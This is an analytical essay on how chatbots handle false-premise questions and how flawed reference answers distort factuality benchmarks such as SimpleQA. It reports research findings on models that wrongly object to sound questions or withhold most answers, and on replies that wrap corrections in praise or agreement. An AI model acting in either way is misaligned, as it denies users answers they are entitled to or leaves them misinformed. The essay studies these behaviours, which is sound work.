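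The last two kinds overlap, since a release of SimpleQA by Google is also an event that never happened. Separating them is still useful because they differ in how easily the question can be corrected. A chatbot can change "Google" to "OpenAI" and give the release date, October 2024, in one sentence. The World Cup question has no obvious correction, because the user might have meant the 2018 tournament or the 2022 one.

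### Why false premises go unnoticed

Listeners usually accept what a speaker presupposes without comment. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to a person who knows nothing about Fred, both will then take it for granted that Fred has children, unless one of them objects. Lewis contrasted conversation, where acting as if something were common ground often makes it so, with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three bad pitches does not change the count to the four that a walk requires.

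Accommodation saves a lot of time and is usually safe, because people tend to know whether their friends have children. But it probably has limits. The MIT lecture notes *Lewis* suggest that a listener might let a presupposition fill a gap in what they know, but raise doubts about whether the listener would give up an existing belief to accept one. Someone who is sure that Fred has no children will probably object.

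Few people have any belief about niche facts, such as who released a particular test or which name a toad had first, so few would object to a false premise about them. There is also less reason than usual to trust the speaker, because someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure fact probably knows less about it than the people who wrote the documents the chatbot learned from.

A chatbot that gives a year for the toad's renaming from *Rhinella marina* to *Bufo marinus* has, in effect, accepted the false premise. Chatbots do this with more serious questions too. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer physicians evaluate chatbot replies to questions drawn from real patients. The replies were generally accurate but often failed to recognise or address false premises in the questions.

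### The argument for correcting them

The case for correction is decades older than ChatGPT. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, described CO-OP, a program that answered typed English questions from a database. The argument behind its design has six steps:

1. People who ask a sincere question think that more than one direct answer could be right.
2. If they believed that the premise was false, they would know either that no direct answer was right or which single answer was.
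3. So people who sincerely ask a question do not believe that its premise is false.
4. In a cooperative conversation, someone who knows that the premise is false and says nothing implicitly confirms it.
5. People who type ordinary language into a computer expect it to follow the ordinary conventions of conversation.
6. A good answer from the computer therefore corrects the premise.

The phrase "which single answer" in step 2 extends the argument beyond presuppositions. If a customer asks a shop, "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?", and no department sells knives, "None" is a true and direct answer, so the question does not strictly presuppose that some department sells knives. Kaplan called this weaker kind of assumption, which all but one of the direct answers imply, a presumption. "No departments sell knives" also answers the question, and it corrects the customer's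 mistaken belief that the shop sells knives, which "None" would leave in place.

Kaplan used the term "stonewalling" for replies that are narrowly correct but leave a false premise uncorrected. In one invented exchange, a user asks which students failed a course in spring 1977, and the computer returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the computer answers no. The user then asks how many passed, and it answers zero. The user learns only after a fourth question that the university did not teach the course that spring.

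CO-OP avoided this by breaking a failed query into parts. Given "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it first searched for matching students. If it found none, it checked whether the database contained any students, any Fs, any linguistics courses, any students with Fs, and so on through the connected parts of the question. It then reported the smallest part that had no match, such as "I don't know of any linguistics courses." These checks added no work to queries that succeeded.

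A database query of this kind finds a match only if every part of it matches something, so a successful search shows that the things mentioned are in the database. A chatbot's answer doesn't show that the question's premise is true, because a language model can produce a plausible year for an event that never happened.

Step 1 of the argument is false for test questions, because their writers know the premise is false. This weakens the argument only a little, since each question stands in for one that a mistaken user might ask, and the model often cannot tell the two apart. Step 4 is more open to dispute, because silence confirms a premise only if the user expects the chatbot to recognize a false premise and point it out. Most users probably do expect this of a chatbot that answers almost everything in a confident tone.

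Doctors already follow something like Kaplan's rule. According to Sambara, Pu and colleagues in *MedRedFlag*, safe medical communication usually means addressing the patient's misconception, then responding to the situation behind the question. The second step matters for factual questions too. A user who asks when Google released SimpleQA probably still wants the release date after being corrected, although there is little to add after "France has no king."

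### Premises that are hard to classify

Some premises are impossible to check. Suppose a question asks who founded a village festival, and the only trace of the festival is one sentence on a tourism website. The festival may have existed, so a chatbot that flatly denies it could be wrong. CO-OP's wording suits this case better, because "I don't know of any" describes only what is in its database. A chatbot could similarly reply that it knows of no reliable record of the festival. Before labeling a premise false, test makers need positive evidence against it, such as a complete list of World Cups or a record of who released SimpleQA. Failing to find any mention of a niche fact is weak evidence that it is false, because so few documents record such facts.

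A premise can also become false after someone writes the question. In 1700, "the present King of France" referred to a real man, and Strawson stressed that people can use the same sentence to make different statements on different occasions. Russell replied, as Cohen recounts, that Strawson's argument would have collapsed if the example had said "in 1905" instead of "present". "Why do zoologists now call the cane toad *Chaunus marinus*?" was a fair question while that name was current. Its premise is now false, and a response that corrects it may be marked wrong against the old reference answer. Test makers can keep the premise true by using Russell's fix and replacing "now" with the relevant year.

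Other premises are true on only one reading of the question. The premise of "Why did the English found New York in 1664?" is true if "found" means taking over and renaming the settlement, but false if it means starting it, which the Dutch did in 1624. A chatbot should answer using the reading that makes the premise true and mention the earlier settlement. A test maker should check that a premise is false on every reasonable reading before labelling the question false-premise.

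### Pedantic corrections

Sometimes a false premise hardly matters. Yablo discusses Strawson's example, "The United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties." There is no such chamber, but listeners know the speaker means the House of Representatives and accept the remark as true. If a user asks how many major parties have members in the U.S. Chamber of Deputies, the answer is two. A chatbot that replies only that no such body exists is unhelpful.

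The same can be true when nobody knows which thing the speaker meant. In another of Strawson's examples, a speaker at Oxford mixes up two professors' titles and says that "the Waynflete Professor of Logic" is older than the speaker. In Yablo's version, the speaker has also confused the two people. If both professors are older than the speaker, the remark still seems correct.

Even CO-OP left some false premises uncorrected. When a user asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters and the database held several, the program listed them all without pointing out that the question assumed there was only one. Kaplan described this as tolerating "sloppy reference".

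How much a false premise matters depends on the user's purpose, which limits the argument for correcting it. Yablo quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which people discuss whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary, wrongly believing that these two are the candidates for president. The mistake makes the discussion a waste of time if they want to decide how to vote, but it makes little difference if they only want to compare the two people's character and ability.

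The user's purpose is often unclear, but a chatbot can usually make a small correction in a few words. "The House of Representatives has members from two major parties" gives the right name without explaining the mistake. Likewise, a reply about how long *Bufo marinus* lives can call the animal *Rhinella marina* and mention the older name in brackets. In cases like these, a grader should accept the answer with or without the correction. A grader should require a correction when the false premise means that no direct answer is right, or when a direct answer would seriously mislead the user.

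## How chatbots handle false premises, and what correcting them costs

Researchers have tested language models on false-premise questions since at least 2021, when Kim and colleagues published *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* They proposed listing a question's presuppositions, checking each one, and writing a reply that takes account of the results, a procedure many later systems follow. Three collections of test questions followed in 2023. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes (QA)² as a set of real search engine queries and CREPE as a set of questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum on Reddit. Researchers used the third collection, FalseQA, to train models as well as test them. All three mix false-premise questions with questions whose presuppositions are all true.

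The sound questions are essential because a chatbot could catch every false premise by objecting to every question. Some later tests left out the sound questions.

### Altered news stories

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. Four leading chatbots, all with web search, correctly answered 88–96% of the ordinary questions about US and Canadian news. The researchers then had another model write questions that each changed one detail of a real story, such as who did something or when. These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". Each chatbot was given 100 of them, and accuracy fell to 19–70%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

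The researchers separately recorded whether each chatbot noticed the altered detail, meaning that it flagged or corrected the detail in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Released | Noticed the false premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 36% | 19% |

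All four models are now more than a year old, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The gap between the last two columns is more interesting because it shows that Claude noticed the false premise in at least 32 questions that it still got wrong, while Grok got at least 11 questions right without noticing the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a false premise and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities. They think Grok's search often found the correct facts anyway, while Claude spotted the error and then failed to find the right alternative or chose the wrong option.

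The scoring allows another explanation. One altered question asks what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave the figure as 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The most helpful reply would be "53%, but that figure comes from the Center for Progressive Reform", which is not among the six options. A chatbot that notices the wrong attribution can choose "53%", the same answer as a chatbot that missed it, or it can choose "Insufficient information to answer" and leave out the figure it found.

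Suzgun and colleagues describe the correct choice in two ways. In the body of the paper, a chatbot is right if it rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts. In the abstract and a chart caption, accuracy means abstaining. If only abstaining counted, a helpful correction would be scored as wrong, and some of Claude's apparent failures may be such corrections. Counting "53%" as correct would give credit to chatbots that accepted the false attribution.

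Abstaining is clearly right on another question, which asks who was in a group of six avalanche survivors. The article described the nine people who died. Each of the five substantive options lists nine people, so a careful reader could rule them all out by adding up the numbers.

The two questions call for different replies, and a single "insufficient information" option suits only the second. The fall in accuracy shows that chatbots often chose an option the researchers considered wrong, but it overstates how often a user would have been misinformed. Suzgun and colleagues call the altered questions "suggestive probes" because they cover only four days of news in English and one way of introducing errors.

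### Grading the correction and the answer separately

Written replies avoid the problem of the missing option, because a grader can assess the correction and the answer separately. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale that does this. A reply scores 1 if it accepts the false claim, 4 if it identifies most of the false claims but does not adequately answer the corrected question, and 5 if it does both.

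The results support the idea that correcting errors and answering accurately are separate abilities. After the researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples, the share of replies that corrected most of the errors rose from 36% to 74%, while accuracy rose only from 30% to 45%. Ignorance also doesn't fully explain such failures. Another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered 75% of correctly worded questions but only 15% of false-premise questions built from the same facts.

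The same team designed DEDUCE, a procedure in which the model splits a question into separate claims, checks them, drafts a plan for its reply, criticises the plan and then answers. Llama's accuracy with DEDUCE was about 70%. But the main results cover only misleading questions, so they do not show how often DEDUCE would make a model object to a sound question.

### Altered facts and invented things

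Software can now produce false-premise questions in bulk. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, built a program that takes a fact from a Wikipedia sentence with a citation, breaks it into parts, hides one part to serve as the answer and changes another, such as a surname, country, date or quantity. For example, it produced a question about which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*, with the reference answer "False premise question".

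A fifth of the test's 1,000 questions have a false premise. When the researchers gave the models retrieved documents, GPT-5 identified 50.5% of these questions and GPT-4.1 only 2.8%, although both models correctly answered more than 80% of the simple questions without a false premise.

The prompt told models to reply "False premise question" when a premise was false, and the grader's instructions gave credit only for replies containing that phrase. A model that named the formation and the country where it really lies would get no credit. GPT-4.1's very low score may therefore reflect a tendency to answer the question the writer must have meant. Such answers would often serve the user well enough, but they went against the instructions.

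Scores on false-premise questions can also be misleadingly high. Without documents, DeepSeek-R1 identified 39.5% of these questions and Llama 4 Scout 31%, compared with 24% for GPT-5. But Do and colleagues found that the first two models tended to call any question a false-premise question, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean they are better at detecting errors.

Other questions ask about things that do not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) included such questions in an audit of the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. The model gave a confident, made-up answer to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, while three other small models did so between 7.3% and 26.4% of the time. The Apple model declined only 0.7% of 150 sound questions, so it was not generally cautious.

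These rates depend on mechanical scoring rules. The grader searched each reply for set phrases that refuse or challenge the premise, so it could miss a correction worded differently. An invented answer counted only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model nearly always rated its confidence close to 99 on factual questions. A model that made things up with less confidence would have looked better.

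Pandey and colleagues almost eliminated the invented answers by asking the model each question five times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the system also withheld most answers to 103 ordinary factual questions, answering only 28.2% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 42.7% to about 23% (0.282 × 0.828). Withholding an answer also leaves the user unaware that the premise is false.

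Test makers who use invented names don't have to prove that the thing doesn't exist. But a chatbot may have trouble telling an invented name from a rare one. If a model's training data includes only the name *Rhinella marina* for the cane toad, the model might take the synonym *Chaunus marinus* for an invention. Training it to reject unfamiliar names would make this mistake more likely.

### Corrections that readers miss

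A correction helps only if the user recognises it as one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models responded to requests for help that contained false statements, in five languages. In a typical request, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms related to a false statement from a textbook. This is not strictly a false-premise question, because the student states the error outright, but the model must still either correct something the user did not ask about or let it pass.

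The models disputed the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. In 29.4% of all replies, they combined the objection with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. Replies averaged almost 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading replies. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers called the false statement inaccurate in 46.7% of ratings after reading an explicit refutation, and in 28.7% after reading a reply that objected only indirectly, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. The German figures were similar.

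Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, fell significantly only after replies that first agreed and then objected indirectly. These participants also had more education than the others, and individual responses varied widely, so language or culture may not explain the difference.

These replies were much longer than a typical answer to a niche question, and readers are less likely to overlook a correction in a two-sentence reply. Even so, a grader who accepts any sign of doubt will pass replies that many readers would not take as corrections. It is safer to require a plain statement of what is false.

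The researchers also tried making the models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". This increased the number of objections to false statements, but some models also objected to more true ones.

### What correction does to sound questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen examined this side effect across four sets of questions. Besides (QA)² and CREPE, they used Cancer-Myth, the set of patient questions that physicians helped to check, and Syn-QA², which alters database facts to produce questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Each set included sound questions too. The researchers tested four small open models and the larger Gemini 3 Flash, giving them different amounts of supporting text, and compared these approaches:

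- Ask the question directly, without mentioning false premises.
- Tell the model to look for errors before it answers.
- Ask the model whether the question has a false premise, then tell it to explain the error or to answer, depending on the result.
- List the presuppositions, check them and reply accordingly. The researchers tried three versions of this procedure, one of them called PreWoMe.
- Let a program rewrite the instructions repeatedly to improve scores on practice questions.
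- Switch off parts of the model that earlier work had linked to accepting false premises.
- Train the model on examples of both kinds of question.

Not every approach was practical for every model or set. Only Qwen2.5 7B received the extra training, for instance.

A language model graded the replies on two scales from 1 to 5. For a false-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it ignores or reinforces the error and 5 if it clearly identifies and explains it. For a sound question, a reply scores 1 if it wrongly says the question has a false premise and 5 if it answers without suggesting there is one. The table shows average scores for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without supporting text, calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report.

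| Approach | False-premise questions | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 2.19 | 5.00 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| List presuppositions and check each | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 |
| Ask first whether there is a false premise | 4.70 | 1.21 |
| Instructions tuned on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 |

Asking chatbots the question directly gave the worst score on false-premise questions and the best on sound ones. Asking them about false premises first nearly reversed these results, and Gemini then wrongly rejected almost every sound question. Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern in almost all their experiments.

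Correcting more false premises often lowers scores on sound questions, but the size of the loss varies a good deal between systems. On CREPE, Gemini with PreWoMe earned the top score on 71–73% of false-premise questions, compared with 49–70% when asked directly. Its share of top scores on sound questions fell only from 99–100% to 94–95%. Gemini's losses were also fairly small on (QA)².

Training produced the most extreme failure, a Qwen model that wrongly rejected every sound question on Cancer-Myth. Its false-premise training examples were all about cancer, while its sound ones came from a general collection because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions. The model probably learned that questions about cancer have false premises. On CREPE, where both kinds of example came from the same forum, the trained model answered 92% of sound questions without objection but clearly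 corrected at most 13% of false premises.

Neither scale measures whether the model gives the right answer. A fluent but false answer to a sound question can score 5, and so can a good correction that leaves out what the user wanted to know. The results are strong evidence that these methods make models object too often, but weaker evidence about overall accuracy, because checking a question's presuppositions could also make the answers better or worse.

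### Why the checks reject true presuppositions

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the step of listing presuppositions. They gave the checkers presuppositions that people had identified or that came directly from the database, and had every checker label each one true or false.

| Checker and evidence | Cancer-Myth: false ones rejected | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted | Syn-QA²: false ones rejected | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted |
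|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all passages | 100% | 7% | 97% | 9% |

A high rate in the columns for false presuppositions does not by itself show that a checker can tell false presuppositions from true ones. A checker that labelled everything false would score 100% in those columns and 0% in the others, and Qwen came close to doing this. More evidence did not reliably help. On Syn-QA², Llama accepted 44% of true presuppositions when it had the four most relevant passages, but 13% when it had all of them.

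Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject what they cannot verify. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they allowed the checkers to reply only "true" or "false". With a third option for uncertainty, a chatbot could answer the question and mention that it couldn't confirm one detail. This would be especially useful for niche questions.

The Cancer-Myth figures probably overstate the problem. In one sound question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end her pregnancy. The researchers reduced this to the presupposition that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment. The advice may suit that patient without being true in general, and the checker was given the presupposition without her story, so rejecting it would be reasonable. The Syn-QA² figures are more reliable because their facts come straight from a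 database and depend less on context.

Even the best figures in the table would lead to many mistaken objections in practice. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise and each question has one presupposition to check. Gemini with web search would catch about 122 of the 130 false premises, but it would also reject about 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. It would wrongly reject sound questions more often if they had several presuppositions. If it accepts each true presupposition with probability 0.76, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts all three in a sound question with three presuppositions is 0.76³, or about 0.44.

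### How many questions have a false premise

How much these mistakes matter overall depends on how often people ask false-premise questions. Wang and colleagues estimated the share at 13% and combined the two scores accordingly:

Weighted score = 0.13 × false-premise score + 0.87 × sound-question score

As an example, imagine two systems. The Corrector scores 4.5 on false-premise questions and 4.4 on sound ones. The Answerer scores 2.5 and 4.9.

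- Corrector: 0.13 × 4.5 + 0.87 × 4.4 = 4.41
- Answerer: 0.13 × 2.5 + 0.87 × 4.9 = 4.59

The Answerer scores higher overall, although it handles false premises much worse. Let *p* be the share of false-premise questions. The Corrector scores 2.0 points more than the Answerer on each of these and 0.5 points less on each sound question, so the systems tie when 2.0*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.20. The Corrector scores higher overall when more than 20% of the questions have false premises.

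By this measure, Wang and colleagues found that asking directly worked best. On Cancer-Myth, however, Gemini did about as well with instructions tuned on both kinds of question. Based on the scores in the earlier table, the tuned instructions would overtake asking directly at a share of about 12%, just below the estimate of 13%. PreWoMe would overtake it at about 37%, and asking first about false premises would do so at 60%.

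The 13% comes from 100 questions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With a sample this small, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the rate at which the Corrector and the Answerer tie. The labels were also uncertain, since a second annotator disagreed with the first on 15 of the 100 questions, more than the 13 labelled as having a false premise.

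Earlier estimates were higher, at 21% in Kim and colleagues' 2021 study and 25% in CREPE. Many tests contain a far higher share of false premises than that, and Wang and colleagues list Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench (2026) among those that overrepresent them. The share may be higher in medicine and law, where people often ask about things they do not understand well. The same could be true of niche questions, but the WildChat sample is poor evidence about them because the annotators discarded questions they could not label without specialist knowledge.

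The formula also treats a point lost on either scale as equally harmful. If failing to correct a false premise did twice as much harm as objecting to a sound question, the Corrector would overtake the Answerer at a share of 11% instead of 20%. That weighting might be reasonable for questions about cancer treatment, but probably not for questions about when zoologists renamed a toad. Test makers should therefore publish the two scores separately, so others can combine them using a share and a weighting that fit their own users.

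## Reference answers that are wrong or too narrow

A question can have one clear reading and a true premise and still produce a misleading mark, because the fault lies in the reference answer or in how the grader applies it. There are three possibilities:

- The reference answer is false, as when an evaluator stores *Bufo marinus* as the cane toad's current name.
- The reference answer is true but too narrow, because other answers are also true. SimpleQA had a question about the year in which the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015.
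- The reference answer is sound but the grader misapplies it. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, the scoring program rejected "the entire limb" because the stored answer was "entire_limb", with an underscore.

### OpenAI's check of SimpleQA

After finishing SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader, a version of ChatGPT, marked 56 of the answers (5.6%) incorrect. Wei and colleagues read all 56 to find out why.

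| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The trainer misread the source | 6 |

The 28 faulty items are 2.8% of the sample, hence OpenAI's estimate of about 3%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be from about 2% to 4%. The most common faults were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one right answer. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for which History.com and Wikipedia give different dates.

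The grader's mistakes were more than half as common as the faulty items, although Wei and colleagues disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300 model replies they read.

The true share of faulty items may be higher than 3%, because this check finds a fault only when the third trainer's answer differs from the stored one. Like the second trainer's check, it can miss an error in a Wikipedia article that every trainer used. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, gives some idea of what agreement between annotators can miss. Its makers dropped 338 of 1,501 candidate questions after comparing answers from annotators on different crowdsourcing platforms. Experts then rejected 226 (19%) of the remaining questions, though not necessarily because the answers were wrong.

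### What Google removed

Haas and colleagues found many more questions to remove when they made SimpleQA Verified. After cutting near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They used several search-enabled models and the web pages OpenAI's trainers had cited to look for conflicting evidence. They removed 101 non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources supporting different answers, and 44 numeric questions for which at least one source's figure differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. For some other questions, they corrected the reference answer instead.

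They also gave many numeric answers an acceptable range. OpenAI's instructions had required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, so the grader rejected a reply that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new rules allow a margin of about 1% for most quantities between 51 and 10,000 and about 5% for most larger ones. Small counts and inherently exact quantities must still match exactly.

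The table shows how these steps changed the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Haas and colleagues report it.

| Stage | Questions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing non-numeric questions | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing numeric questions | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |

The model was the same throughout, so the whole 4.4-point rise came from changes to the test. Some of the rise in the first two steps may have come from removing questions that were hard as well as disputed. The last step is easier to interpret because the questions stayed the same. Gemini attempted nearly all of them, so a gain of 1.9 points means about 20 of its answers changed from incorrect to correct.

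Ranges can also let wrong answers through. The reference answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, with an accepted range of 103 to 107 km. One model replied that the organisers had shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. The new grader marks this correct, although the race had a definite length and 103 km may be wrong.

### Why the second share is larger

Google removed 11.9% of the questions (145 of 1,218), about four times OpenAI's estimate. Google's broader standard explains some of the difference. OpenAI's check could flag a question only if the third trainer gave a different answer, while Google's reviewers could remove one because a search turned up a conflicting source.

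When Haas and colleagues at Google had to choose among questions that shared a source or covered an overrepresented topic, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This preference tends to keep faulty questions, as does OpenAI's rule that at least one model had to be wrong.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions (3%) are faulty, and models miss 95% of the faulty questions and 40% of the sound ones. On average, they will miss 28.5 faulty questions and 388 sound ones. If a test maker keeps only the missed questions, the faulty share rises to 28.5 / (28.5 + 388), or about 7%.

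Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the same relationship as a formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of faulty items before filtering, c is the share of faulty items that survive the filter, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the faulty share among the survivors. In the example, θ = 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.4165, or about 0.07, as before. The faulty share rises whenever the filter removes sound items at a higher rate than faulty ones.

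Google's broader standard for removing questions probably accounts for much of the difference between 3% and its 12%. Filtering alone probably doesn't explain it. For filtering to raise the faulty share from 3% to 12%, the models would have to miss only about 22% of sound questions, which seems too few when GPT-4o alone missed more than 60% of the test. Google also used the filter only to choose among some of the questions.

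Guo measured the effect directly on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because other researchers had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. That share rose to 28% among the images that one image classifier missed, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers missed. The pattern was similar in VQA v2, a test that asks questions about pictures. Ten people had answered each question, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them had given it. The share of disputed answers was 19% overall and 66% among questions that all six models missed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the ImageNet results.

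Careful checking can remove many of the wrong reference answers that build up when a dataset keeps only items that models get wrong. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear images of single objects from photographs that a classifier had misclassified. An annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA kept questions that fooled models but removed those that annotators judged invalid, and only 10.5% of its answers were disputed.

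SimpleQA had a safeguard of this kind, because the second trainer answered each question after the first had confirmed that a model got it wrong. Haas and colleagues at Google used the opposite order in their final steps. They removed the disputed questions first, then discarded 73 that all the leading models answered correctly, and Gemini's F1 score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. Discarding those 73 would have raised the share of any remaining faults only slightly, since they were less than 7% of the set.

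Faulty items also make up a different share of a model's errors than of the test. *KLEAR* (2026) analysed 5,808 incorrect responses to three tests and attributed 342 (5.9%) to defective questions, including some with wrong reference answers. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty items will account for a larger share of their errors.

### How ambiguity caps a score

A short calculation gives the amount that ambiguous questions cost a model that knows every fact. Suppose that a share *a* of the questions are ambiguous, each with *k* equally good readings of which the grader accepts only one, and that the model chooses among the readings at random. It answers all the clear questions correctly, and they make up 1 − *a* of the test. On the ambiguous ones, it chooses the accepted reading with probability 1/*k*. Its average accuracy is therefore:

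(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k* = 1 − *a*(1 − 1/*k*)

The cap is 98.5% if 3% of the questions have two readings, and 94% if 12% do. The same formula applies to a clear question with several true answers, such as the one about Lennon's car. A false reference answer lowers the cap more, because a fully informed model will always be marked wrong on that question.

The loss exceeds a gap *g* between two models when *a*(1 − 1/*k*) > *g*. If each ambiguous question has two readings, this happens when the share of ambiguous questions is more than twice the gap. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, 1.9 points above the score Claude Mythos Preview reached four months later. The loss would exceed that gap if more than 3.8% of the questions had two readings. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were 0.7 points apart in accuracy, so any share above 1.4% would be enough.

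A loss larger than the gap between two models is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. If both models choose readings at random, they lose the same amount on average, though luck can still separate their scores slightly. On a test of 1,000 questions, 30 of which have two readings, the difference between two fully informed models would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Consistent habits matter more, since the scores would differ by the full 3 points if one model always chose the question writer's reading and the other never did. A model that relies heavily on Wikipedia may have such an advantage on SimpleQA, because most of the reference answers have a Wikipedia page among their sources. Misreadings lower the scores of less informed models by less, as choosing the right reading doesn't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

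Other papers give similar warnings. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test about common misconceptions, estimated that people would disagree with 2–6% of its evaluations and cautioned that very small differences between models might come from the evaluation itself. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work by Northcutt and colleagues, who found that tests with many errors can lead people to choose the weaker model. But the effect is not always large. When Guo rescored half of the ImageNet-Hard test using corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only one point and no top-ten model moved by more than two places, even though 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

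### True answers from another source

A chatbot with search may find a well-supported answer that differs from the reference answer. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors that six chatbots made on the unaltered BBC News questions. In the largest category, 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it answered from a related source that gave different details.

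For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language maritime reports put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that relied on the English reports chose the wrong option. This was a mistake if the question clearly asked for the figure in a particular article, but if it asked only what share of mariners are Indian, the reference answer was too narrow. Other errors in the category were more clearly the chatbot's fault, such as giving a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. The 32.7% is therefore an upper limit on errors caused by narrow reference answers. It amounts to 490 of 12,600 replies, or about 4%.

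Suzgun and colleagues also found defects in the reference answers. They corrected four that were plainly broken, including two for questions in which two options had identical text, and this changed fewer than 30 of the 12,600 results. Other items were harder to settle, such as one asking for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles, but the usual figure is 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles), and each figure matched a different option. The researchers kept the article's figure as the only correct answer but acknowledged that the question was arguably ambiguous. Elsewhere in the paper, they list converting 2,500 miles to 4,096 km as an example of a model error.

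Some reference answers were rounded or missing a qualifier. One was "about six million viewers", although a weighted average came to 4.95 million. In other questions, "more than 34%" in the article became "34%" in the options, and "less than C$5m" became "C$5m". A chatbot that calculated the more exact figure or took the qualifier into account could lose credit. Suzgun and colleagues say the combined effect on accuracy is limited but not negligible.

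In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to write questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They revised each question until several models repeatedly failed it. The hardest set has 111 questions that five models, including GPT-4.1, all missed in 10–15 attempts. At least two graduate-level reviewers and an expert checked each question, and the researchers recorded when its answer last changed and when to review it again.

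On the larger set of 254 questions, search made some models more accurate and others less so. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. Conflicting results were less of a problem than unhelpful ones. With search, o3 answered 34.7% of questions correctly when some of the expected results contained the right answer and others were misleading, compared with 30.0% when none contained it.

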